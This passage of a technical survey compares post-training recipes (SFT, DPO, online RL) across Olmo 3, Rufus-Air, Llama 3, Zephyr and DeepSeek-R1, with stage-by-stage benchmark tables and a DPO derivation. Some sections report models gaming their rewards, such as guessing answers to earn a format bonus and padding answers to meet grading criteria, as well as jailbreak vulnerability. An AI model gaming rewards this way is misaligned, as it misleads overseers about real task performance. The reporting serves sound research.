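With sixteen attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1.6 per cent if the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, 15 per cent if it succeeds once in a hundred and 81 per cent if it succeeds once in ten. If SFT raises the success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, about fifty times as many prompts produce a useful update. Format matters too, because a checker that cannot find the final answer gives a correct solution no credit. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats SFT as the stage that builds broad competence and RL as the stage that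 refines it.

The argument for a preference stage between supervised and online training is that it can improve a model when imitation no longer does. A model stops gaining from example answers once they are no better than those it has already learned from. Comparing two answers can still show how to improve, even if neither is good enough to copy.

### Tülu 3 and its successors

Tülu 3, from 2024, is a public recipe that applies SFT, DPO and online RL in that order. Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*, a post about the largest version, lists the steps. The team first collected and synthesised prompts aimed at particular skills, then ran SFT on selected prompts and answers. For DPO, it combined pairs written by the model itself with pairs from other sources. The last training stage, which the team named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used tasks such as mathematics and instruction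 following.

For the 405-billion-parameter model, 16 GPUs ran one copy to generate answers while 240 GPUs did the training. Ai2's later 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 160 GPUs for generation and 64 for training, because its answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

Ai2 applied the recipe to its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the RL stage as consistently effective at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter version that followed, the team switched to GRPO and no longer needed a reward model in the RL stage.

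### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and publish the data, code and checkpoints from every stage. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT set has about 2.3 million examples covering mathematics, code, conversation and safety, with reasoning written mainly by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO then uses 200,000 pairs, and RL uses about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. During RL, programs check the mathematics, the code and the instruction following, while a language model judges the conversation.

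For each prompt in the preference data, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answer marked as better and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the one marked as worse, so the labels did not depend on anyone's preferences. The team calls this delta learning, because the useful information is the difference in quality between the answers. The team tested this on a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3 on ten capability benchmarks. Further SFT on the better answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, with losses on every benchmark. DPO on the pairs, starting from the same checkpoint, raised the average to 72.9.

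Training Olmo to imitate the larger Qwen3 model did harm, even though that model scores well above Olmo on these benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that its answers were weaker than the examples Olmo had already trained on. They also found that DPO worked best when stopped early, so they tuned the number of preference pairs along with the learning rate.

Scores are available for the released 32-billion-parameter model after each stage. Olmo 3.1 is the same model after the team extended RL from 750 steps to 2,300.

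| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL (Olmo 3) | After longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference, AI judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
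| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Much of this fits the claim that the stages complement one another. DPO brought the largest gains in programming and in preference ratings but slightly weakened instruction following, which RL then improved a great deal. The preference ratings fit the claim less well, because RL erased all of the 9.5 points that Olmo 3.1 had gained from DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model had no such loss, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 43.9 to 50.6 with DPO and then to 52.1 with RL.

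Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine, including repeated runs, evaluations and crashes. The published run times allow a rough comparison of the stages:

| Stage | Processors and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one of four learning rates tried | 256 for 36 hours | 9,200 | $18,000 |
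| DPO, one job in the learning-rate sweep | 64 for up to 18 hours | up to 1,150 | up to $2,300 |
| RL for Olmo 3 | 224 for about 5 days | 27,000 | $54,000 |
| Further RL for Olmo 3.1 | 224 for 21 days | 113,000 | $226,000 |

Models can also share early stages. Ai2's Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a written-out reasoning trace, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and added about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. Ai2 then applied DPO on about 260,000 pairs and a further stage of RL.

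### Rufus-Air's eight stages

Amazon's recipe, from September 2026, is longer, with eight stages that each start from the checkpoint the previous one produced. The first stage starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which process each token. The team used public and synthetic data, commissioned no new human labels and trained no teacher model of its own. A node is a machine with eight H200 processors.

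| Stage | Training data | What scores the answers | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.01 million examples | nothing (imitation) | 64 |
| Reasoning RL | 121,000 mathematics, science and puzzle prompts | answer checkers | 8 |
| Coding RL | 29,000 programming problems | software tests | 32 |
| Instruction-following RL | 27,000 prompts and conversations | programs and an AI judge | 8 |
| General agent RL | about 2,000 tool-use tasks | checks on the final state of a database | 16 |
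| Coding agent RL | about 4,000 terminal and software tasks | software tests | 16 |
| Search agent RL | about 2,200 research questions | an AI judge | 16 |
| RL from human feedback (RLHF) | 76,000 conversational prompts | a learned reward model | 8, plus 1 for the reward model |

SFT ran for about 13 days and used 832 node-days, or 160,000 GPU-hours. Chang and colleagues say it used the most compute of the stages they can account for. They planned three passes over the data, but scores on held-out benchmarks stopped improving during the first, so they took a checkpoint from the middle of the run. Node counts alone aren't enough to work out how much compute the RL stages used, since a small cluster may run for a long time. The agent stages also had expenses outside the GPU cluster, such as a service for about 10,000 simultaneous sandboxes that cost around $10,000 a month to maintain.

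In nearly every RL stage, the team selected prompts by how often the current model solved them. In the search stage, the team first removed the questions the model could answer from memory. The model solved 31 per cent of the remaining questions on all eight attempts and 15.5 per cent on none, so almost half would have produced no update. The team therefore kept the questions that the model solved one to three times in eight.

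### Putting the harder-to-game rewards first

Rufus-Air's stages are ordered so that basic skills come before advanced ones and rewards that are hard to game come before rewards that are easy to game. Reasoning and coding come first because a program that compares a final answer with the known solution leaves little room for cheating. RLHF comes last because a learned reward model is the easiest to exploit. The order depends on how much the model could gain by exploiting a reward, whatever the reward's format. Instruction-following RL relies partly on an AI judge, but the team ran it early because the model already followed most instructions and had little to gain from fooling the judge.

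The team did run into reward gaming. In the search stage, the team at first gave a small bonus for stating a final answer in the required format, and the model learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls before an answer could receive a positive reward. In instruction-following RL, the team tried rewarding optional qualities as well as necessary ones. The model then produced long, repetitive answers that covered as many of the criteria as possible, so the team went back to scoring only the necessary ones.

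Chang and colleagues argue that running RLHF last shortens the time the model spends training against a gameable reward, but when the stages are separate, RLHF takes the same number of updates wherever it comes in the sequence. Running it last does have the benefit that no other stage starts from a model with bad habits learned from a faulty reward, but it also leaves no later stage to correct those habits. The order also doesn't protect gains from earlier stages, as the team acknowledges, because every stage changes the same weights.

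### What the stages gained and lost

The following scores show the model before and after each stage. For comparison, they also include the finished model and GLM-4.5-Air, the vendor's own post-trained version of the same base model.

| Stage and benchmark | Before | After | Finished Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL: GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.2 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 73.9 |
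| Reasoning RL: AIME 2025 | 90.8 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 84.2 |
| Coding RL: LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 59.6 |
| Instruction-following RL: IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 33.6 |
| Instruction-following RL: Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 36.0 |
| General agent RL: Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| Coding agent RL: SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
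| Search agent RL: BrowseComp (web research) | 34.2 | 37.2 | 37.1 | 22.7 |
| RLHF: Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 55.0 |
| RLHF: Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 60.3 |

On LiveCodeBench and Tau2-Retail, the team evaluated the stages and the finished models under different conditions, so the first two scores in those rows are comparable only with each other, as are the last two. The Arena-Hard rows are preference ratings by an AI judge, and all the others measure capability. None of the reported benchmarks measures safety, although harmlessness was one aim of the RLHF stage.

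Every stage improved at least one of its target benchmarks, but some scores fell. AIME 2025 fell during reasoning RL, though this may be noise. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and repeated evaluations of the same SFT checkpoint differed by 4.6 points. The small gain on SWE-bench had disappeared by the end of the pipeline. Nobody measured that benchmark between the coding agent stage and the finished model, so either of the last two stages could have caused the loss.

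Creative writing is Rufus-Air's clearest weakness. RLHF raised its score by 14.4 points, but it still finished 7.3 points behind the vendor's version. Six rounds of training on checkable tasks may have weakened the skill, or SFT may never have developed it. The stagewise results can't settle this because they include no creative-writing score from before the end of the search stage. The team had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

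### Why stagewise scores are weak evidence for the sequence

A rise from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench shows that training on precise instructions improved the model's ability to handle them, but not that the earlier stages were necessary or that another order would have done worse. To establish that, a team would have to remove or move one stage, hold everything else fixed and rerun all the later stages. Even with SFT fixed first, the other seven stages of Rufus-Air could run in 5,040 orders. Chang and colleagues say that earlier experiments and the compute budget shaped their sequence, which they describe as "one that worked, not one shown to be optimal".

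The size of some gains is also uncertain. In coding RL, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest LiveCodeBench score and reported that score as the result, which tends to overstate the improvement. The checkpoint after instruction-following RL scored 71.1 on GPQA in one evaluation and 73.4 in another. That 2.3-point difference is larger than the coding agent stage's gain on either of its target benchmarks.

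Comparing Rufus-Air with GLM-4.5-Air avoids some of these problems because both models share a base, but it tests the whole recipe, including the choice of data. Rufus-Air scored 57.8 on IFBench after SFT alone, so more than half of its final lead over GLM-4.5-Air came before any RL. Its lead on AIME 2025 also came from SFT and had shrunk by the end of training.

One experiment bears directly on the order of the stages. The team tried instruction-following RL from both the SFT checkpoint and a checkpoint that had already been through reasoning RL. The later checkpoint gained more, especially on complex instructions. A plausible explanation is that a model has to reason about several constraints before it can satisfy them together. The team gives no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

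### Whether the preference stage earns its place

Several reasoning recipes leave out offline preference optimisation. DeepSeek-R1 and Rufus-Air both go straight from SFT to RL, and Rufus-Air uses a reward model only in online training. Chang and colleagues prefer this to DPO because the reward then acts on the model's own answers instead of a fixed dataset, but they report no run comparing the two.

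In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran RL for 1,000 steps on their 7-billion-parameter model, starting once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint, and averaged the results over ten capability benchmarks.

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT → DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT → RL | 71.9 |
| SFT → DPO → RL | 74.1 |

The full sequence finished 2.2 points ahead of the version without DPO, which supports the team's conclusion that the DPO checkpoint is the better place to start RL. The team also says that RL brings greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT, but these averages don't show that, since RL added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 without it. On this evidence, DPO gives the model a head start that RL mostly preserves.

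Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain the 2.2-point gap. The standard deviation of a ten-benchmark average should be about 0.2 points, based on the variation the team measured on individual benchmarks. But the team trained each arrangement only once, and a second run might have come out differently. A third of the gap comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark, and without it the gap shrinks to 1.6 points. The two RL runs also used somewhat different prompts, because the team filtered the pool for difficulty separately for each starting checkpoint.

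It is also unclear whether the head start would last through a longer RL run. Olmo 3.1 trained for more than twice as many steps as these experiments, and by then the larger model had lost all the gains in preference ratings that it got from DPO. The experiment also used pairs built from a strong and a weak model to improve reasoning. It therefore supports DPO as a way to raise capability, but doesn't show whether comparisons that reflect people's taste in tone or helpfulness would be worth collecting before RL.

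DPO takes little compute, which counts in its favour. At 32 billion parameters, one DPO job needed at most about 4 per cent of the GPU-hours of the first RL run, so even a gain half as large would be worth the compute. However, SFT and DPO together scored higher than SFT and RL, which makes it harder to insist on the full sequence. Ai2 has stopped after DPO when it wanted a quick result. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a preliminary assistant, built on a new model design, that was trained with two rounds of SFT followed by DPO, and no RL.

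## The case for stopping at offline methods

One argument for stopping after SFT and DPO is the mathematical result that, under certain assumptions, DPO on stored comparisons and online RL against a learned reward have the same best solution. If those assumptions hold, a developer could reach that solution from a file of answer pairs. DPO also takes little compute. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's behaviour, each DPO run took five hours on six B200 processors, or 30 GPU-hours. The runs used Olmo 3's settings with a shorter limit of 2,048 tokens, which kept 87 per cent of the answers complete and made training nine times faster.

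A second argument is that alignment often doesn't require new abilities. Zhao and colleagues describe offline preference training as usually reshaping behaviour that a model can already produce. A model that can write both a careful and a reckless answer about ibuprofen mostly needs to learn which one to give, and it can learn that from a comparison of the two. Exploration matters more for a proof the model has never managed to complete.

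### Deriving DPO from the RL objective

Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalised objective that online RL maximises. For a single prompt $x$, some algebra turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \;=\; \beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

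The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and then divided by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the careful answer a probability of 0.2 and the reckless one 0.8, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=0.5$. Multiplying by the reward factor gives 1.48 and 0.80, and dividing by their sum gives optimal probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35.

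This formula is useless for training as it stands, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ answers of 1,000 tokens. But the formula also gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. If $u^*(x,y)$ denotes the other term on the right, the chance that a labeller prefers $y_w$ is

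$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(u^*(x,y_w)-u^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ turns $u^*$ into the implicit reward $u_\theta$, and the DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under $u_\theta$. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this step loses no generality. Every reward function differs from some reward of this form by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model.

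### When the two methods share an optimum

The equivalence requires people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score. A group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A breaks this assumption. The reference model must give every answer some probability, and the language model must be flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$. There must also be enough varied comparisons to determine the relative scores of all the answers that matter. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that DPO is most attractive when the language model can capture the preferences well, but that a separate reward model can do better when data are scarce or the preference model is wrong.

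The condition on the data is the hardest to meet. Suppose a model can answer the headache question in three ways, and the stored pairs compare only two of them, the careful answer and the reckless one. With $\beta=0.1$, the two trained models below have the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on how the ratio of those two answers' probabilities has changed.

| | Careful answer | Reckless answer | Flat refusal (in no pair) | DPO loss |
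|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Model B | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

In online RL, the reward model would score model B's refusals. Offline training can reduce the problem by using pairs that the reference model wrote itself. If another model wrote the pairs and that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a further remedy, which gives less weight to stored answers that the current model is unlikely to write, but reweighting can't supply an answer that no pair contains.

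### Llama 3: six rounds without online RL

Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, is the best-known large model trained this way. In each of six rounds, annotators compared two answers from different models, rated how strongly they preferred one, and sometimes edited the preferred answer to improve it. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It then generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt with the best current model and used the reward model to pick one for SFT. DPO followed, mainly on the newest comparisons and only on pairs with a clear preference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

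Meta used PPO for the final version of Llama 2. When it tried both PPO and DPO for Llama 3, DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests such as IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows precise instructions. This was a strong endorsement of offline training in 2024, before RL with verifiable rewards became common.

Lambert and Timbers confirm that the recipe contained no online RL, but it was not fully offline, because each round's answers came from models that the previous round had improved. Annotators could therefore correct new mistakes as they appeared in the next set of comparisons. The process resembles semi-online training with very long gaps between refreshes, since the SFT stage alone ran for 8,500 to 9,000 updates on the largest models.

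It also did not avoid the computation of sampling. In the earlier example with a 7-billion-parameter model, writing and scoring 30 answers to each of 10,000 prompts would take $8.4\times10^{18}$ operations, more than the entire GRPO pass with eight rollouts and a reward model. It saved engineering work instead, because generation could run as a separate job and the trainer did not have to wait for the slowest answer.

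Training on fresh samples also requires a reliable way to judge them. When Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on its own programming answers, the training didn't help and sometimes made the model worse. The team then ran the generated code through automatic checks and tests and kept only the dialogues that passed.

### Zephyr: a chat model in a few hours

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, showed that a useful chat model could be trained with little compute. They started from Mistral 7B, ran SFT on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and then applied DPO to comparisons on 64,000 prompts. Each prompt had four answers from various models, all scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring answer was treated as preferred, and one of the other three was chosen at random as rejected. A run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours,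 not counting the compute used to write and score the data.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, while Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RL, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 chooses between each answer and one from an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6 per cent of the time and Llama 2 Chat 92.7 per cent. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes Nvidia's alignment software, repeated Zephyr's recipe and reached 7.60 on MT-Bench.

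Tunstall and colleagues also tested the stages separately, with one pass over the data for each:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

Without SFT, the model failed to learn the chat format and filled its answers with the markers that separate speakers. Training on the preferred answers alone lowered scores on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so the improvement came from comparing them with worse answers. The gain from DPO is clear on MT-Bench but smaller than the margin of error on AlpacaEval. The released model was trained on the comparisons three times, which raised both scores further even though it already ranked every training pair correctly after the first pass.

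Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues left safety out of the project, and the model wrote a scam text message on request, with a disclaimer at the end. Zephyr's results therefore support the offline recipe only for helpful conversation.

### Who still stops at offline methods

Small models for phones and laptops are now the clearest case for stopping at offline methods. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) covers models from 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters, trained with SFT, offline preference optimisation and then merging, which combines the weights of several trained versions. Liquid chose offline methods because they balance capability with speed of iteration. The SFT checkpoint wrote five answers for each of about a million conversations. Several language models scored these alongside the existing answers, and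 the best and worst for each conversation formed a pair. Filtering left about 700,000 pairs, many of them on-policy at the start of training.

LFM2-2.6B scored 79.6 on IFEval, against 71.4 for the slightly larger Llama 3.2 3B and 85.6 for Qwen3-4B. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 63.6 against Qwen3-4B's 85.6. Liquid ran these tests itself, and they measure capability. The gap in mathematics can't be attributed to the missing RL stage, because Qwen3-4B is larger and was trained on more than three times as much text.

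The recipe also suits developers who adapt an existing model. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes SFT for Wolof, a West African language, followed by trials of DPO on 233,804 pairs from Olmo 3. None of the pairs was in Wolof, because they were meant to restore general assistant behaviour. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports repeated cycles of SFT and DPO on a much larger model, Ling, a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters. The best earlier model refined the data for each new cycle.

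Some developers could stop even sooner, after SFT. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that DPO added only marginal improvements to strong SFT in a model the size of GPT-2. One of its two tasks was deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each such question has one right answer, so comparing that answer with a wrong one adds little once SFT has demonstrated the right one.

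Other teams have moved on from offline training. The first *Apertus* (2025) models, from a group of Swiss universities, were trained with SFT and one alignment stage on preference data. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) added RL with verifiable rewards and an online form of DPO. From the same 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint, offline DPO left the IFEval score at 80, while online DPO raised it to 86. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) also reports significantly better agreement with human preferences from online DPO than from the offline version. Offline DPO still had a role in the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, which gave short, brittle answers when the team applied online DPO without it.

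### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Model B in the earlier table shows a known failure of DPO. Its loss improved from 0.69 to 0.56, but the probability of the careful answer fell from 0.40 to 0.19. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it by using DPO on a single prompt to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

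The cause lies in how a model scores words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, multiplies these by the numbers that represent the text so far, and adds up the products. DPO shifts the representation of the text towards the preferred word's numbers minus the rejected word's. Suppose the preferred word "No" is $(-1,\,0)$, the rejected word "Never" is $(-1.2,\,1)$, and "Yes" is $(1,\,0)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(0.2,\,-1)$, and a step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −1.24 and "Yes" by +0.2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. The subtraction removes more of the preferred answer when the two answers have more in common.

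This can damage safety. Razin and colleagues tried to use preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred answers also become less likely on test prompts, and links the problem to datasets whose paired answers are similar in meaning.

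The usual remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer, as Meta did for Llama 3 with a weight of 0.2. In the three-answer example, this raises the SFT model's total loss to 0.88, model A's to 0.61 and model B's to 0.89, so model B no longer counts as an improvement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses a similar term for a 4-billion-parameter model. Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss. Both answers contain these tokens, so the loss tries to raise and lower their probability at the same time, and Meta suspected that this caused repeated endings and sudden stops.

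Razin and colleagues found in their safety experiments that filtering the training data worked better than adding the extra term. They removed the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations in the model, which prevented the fall in refusals. This similarity depends on the model, so a developer has to compute it again for each new one.

### When length or style stands in for quality

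The DPO loss adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in an answer, so a longer answer can change the loss more. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and 0.1, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60 even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

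Length normalisation divides each implicit reward by the number of tokens in its answer. In this example the two rewards become equal, and the loss stays at 0.69. Liquid and the Apertus team used this version for offline training. It needs a larger $\beta$ because the change per token is small. The Apertus value of 25, divided by 300 tokens, is about 0.08. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* adopted length normalisation because the model could otherwise have learned 447 pairs about style from length alone. For its pairs about choosing software tools, the study avoided this problem by copying the preferred answer and changing only the tool's name to make the rejected one.

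Normalisation corrects the arithmetic but leaves any bias in the labels. If the longer answer wins 70 per cent of comparisons, always picking the longer answer matches the labels about as often as InstructGPT's reward models did. Song lists several biases in AI judges, including preferences for long answers, for answers from their own model family and for whichever answer comes first. Developers can counter the order bias by showing each pair in both orders, but length is harder to separate from quality. Preference training raised the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model's AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, but its average answer also grew from 253 to 495 tokens. The model followed precise instructions about as well as before, but some of the higher score may reflect length alone.

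Style can spread the same way, and developers mostly deal with it by cleaning the data. Meta removed excess emojis and exclamation marks and limited how many examples contained phrases such as "I apologize". Tunstall and colleagues filtered out dialogues in which the assistant began with "I don't have personal experiences", after an early model said this when asked how to clean a car.

Biased labels are a weak reason to use online RL, since a reward model trained on the same comparisons would learn the same preference for length. Likelihood displacement is a stronger reason. In online RL the model generates its own training answers, so it will produce the ones that have become too likely, and the reward can then lower their probability.

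## The case for online reinforcement learning as the main stage

One argument for making online RL the main stage, with little or no supervised training before it, is that imitation limits how a model learns to reason. People who write up a solution usually omit the false starts and the checking, so a model that copies their solutions learns to omit them too. Online RL needs only a way to score the result, which leaves the model free to reason in whatever way produces right answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave this as their reason for training a model with no SFT.

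### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: RL on a base model

The experiment started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The team used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward for GRPO gave equal weight to a correct answer, which a program checked, and correct use of the tags. The team did not use learned reward models in this run because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale RL. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

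R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant, started from the same base model but went through SFT and a more conventional RL stage, and scored 39.2. On GPQA's science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1. These scores measure capability, and they are the best single piece of evidence for this view.

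The model's reasoning also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Some of the late growth occurred because the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

Even without SFT, the model had seen worked examples in pretraining. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, they ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model and so could not have learned from one. It reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. RL evidently doesn't need reasoning traces from another model, although the result was far below R1-Zero's.

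### Why DeepSeek put supervised training back

R1-Zero was hard to use. It switched between Chinese and English within a chain of reasoning, its text was difficult to read, and after reasoning at length it gave an answer with no explanation. The reward didn't discourage this, since a correct answer earned full credit in any mixture of languages. The training tasks all had checkable answers, so the model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, it scored 46.6, below its base model's 58.6.

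For DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore used four stages:

1. A small SFT stage, or "cold start", used thousands of examples. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, the team kept those that were correct and readable, and annotators rewrote some in a conversational style. A language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results.
2. RL on reasoning tasks followed, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language.
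3. The resulting model wrote new solutions, and the team kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and ran SFT on the whole set.
4. A final RL stage of 1,700 steps combined checkable tasks with learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The learned rewards applied only in the last 400 steps, because with longer training the helpfulness reward kept rising while programming performance fell.

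| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1: cold-start SFT | R1: reasoning RL | R1: second SFT | R1: final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
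| AlpacaEval 2 (preference, AI judge) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Guo and colleagues say they added the cold start mainly to improve user experience, and the scores are consistent with that. After all four stages, R1 scored only 1.9 points above R1-Zero on AIME and 4.3 points below it on GPQA, but far above it on instruction following and preference ratings. The exception is programming, where the cold-start checkpoint already scored higher than R1-Zero.

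The second SFT stage restarted from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than the RL checkpoint, so RL influenced it only through training text. The model still scored 78.1 on AIME, so imitation was enough to pass on the solutions RL had found. Lambert and Timbers also describe RL as the main driver in R1, with SFT used to distil and refine what RL produces. The final RL stage produced the largest gain in preference ratings after the cold start, 25.5 points, so the case for online RL isn't limited to mathematics.

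In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency got steadily worse without the language reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores.

R1's safety results are much less favourable. DeepSeek tested its models on risky questions with the external filter switched off. When the questions included a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3 36.4 per cent. R1's result shows that a model can make large gains in reasoning and still be easy to misuse, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to RL.

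Not every model needs its own large RL run, because a small model can do much better by training on the outputs of a larger one that has been through RL. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for over 10,000 steps and reached 47.0 on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6 after SFT on R1's 800,000 examples.

### RL's share of the gains in other models

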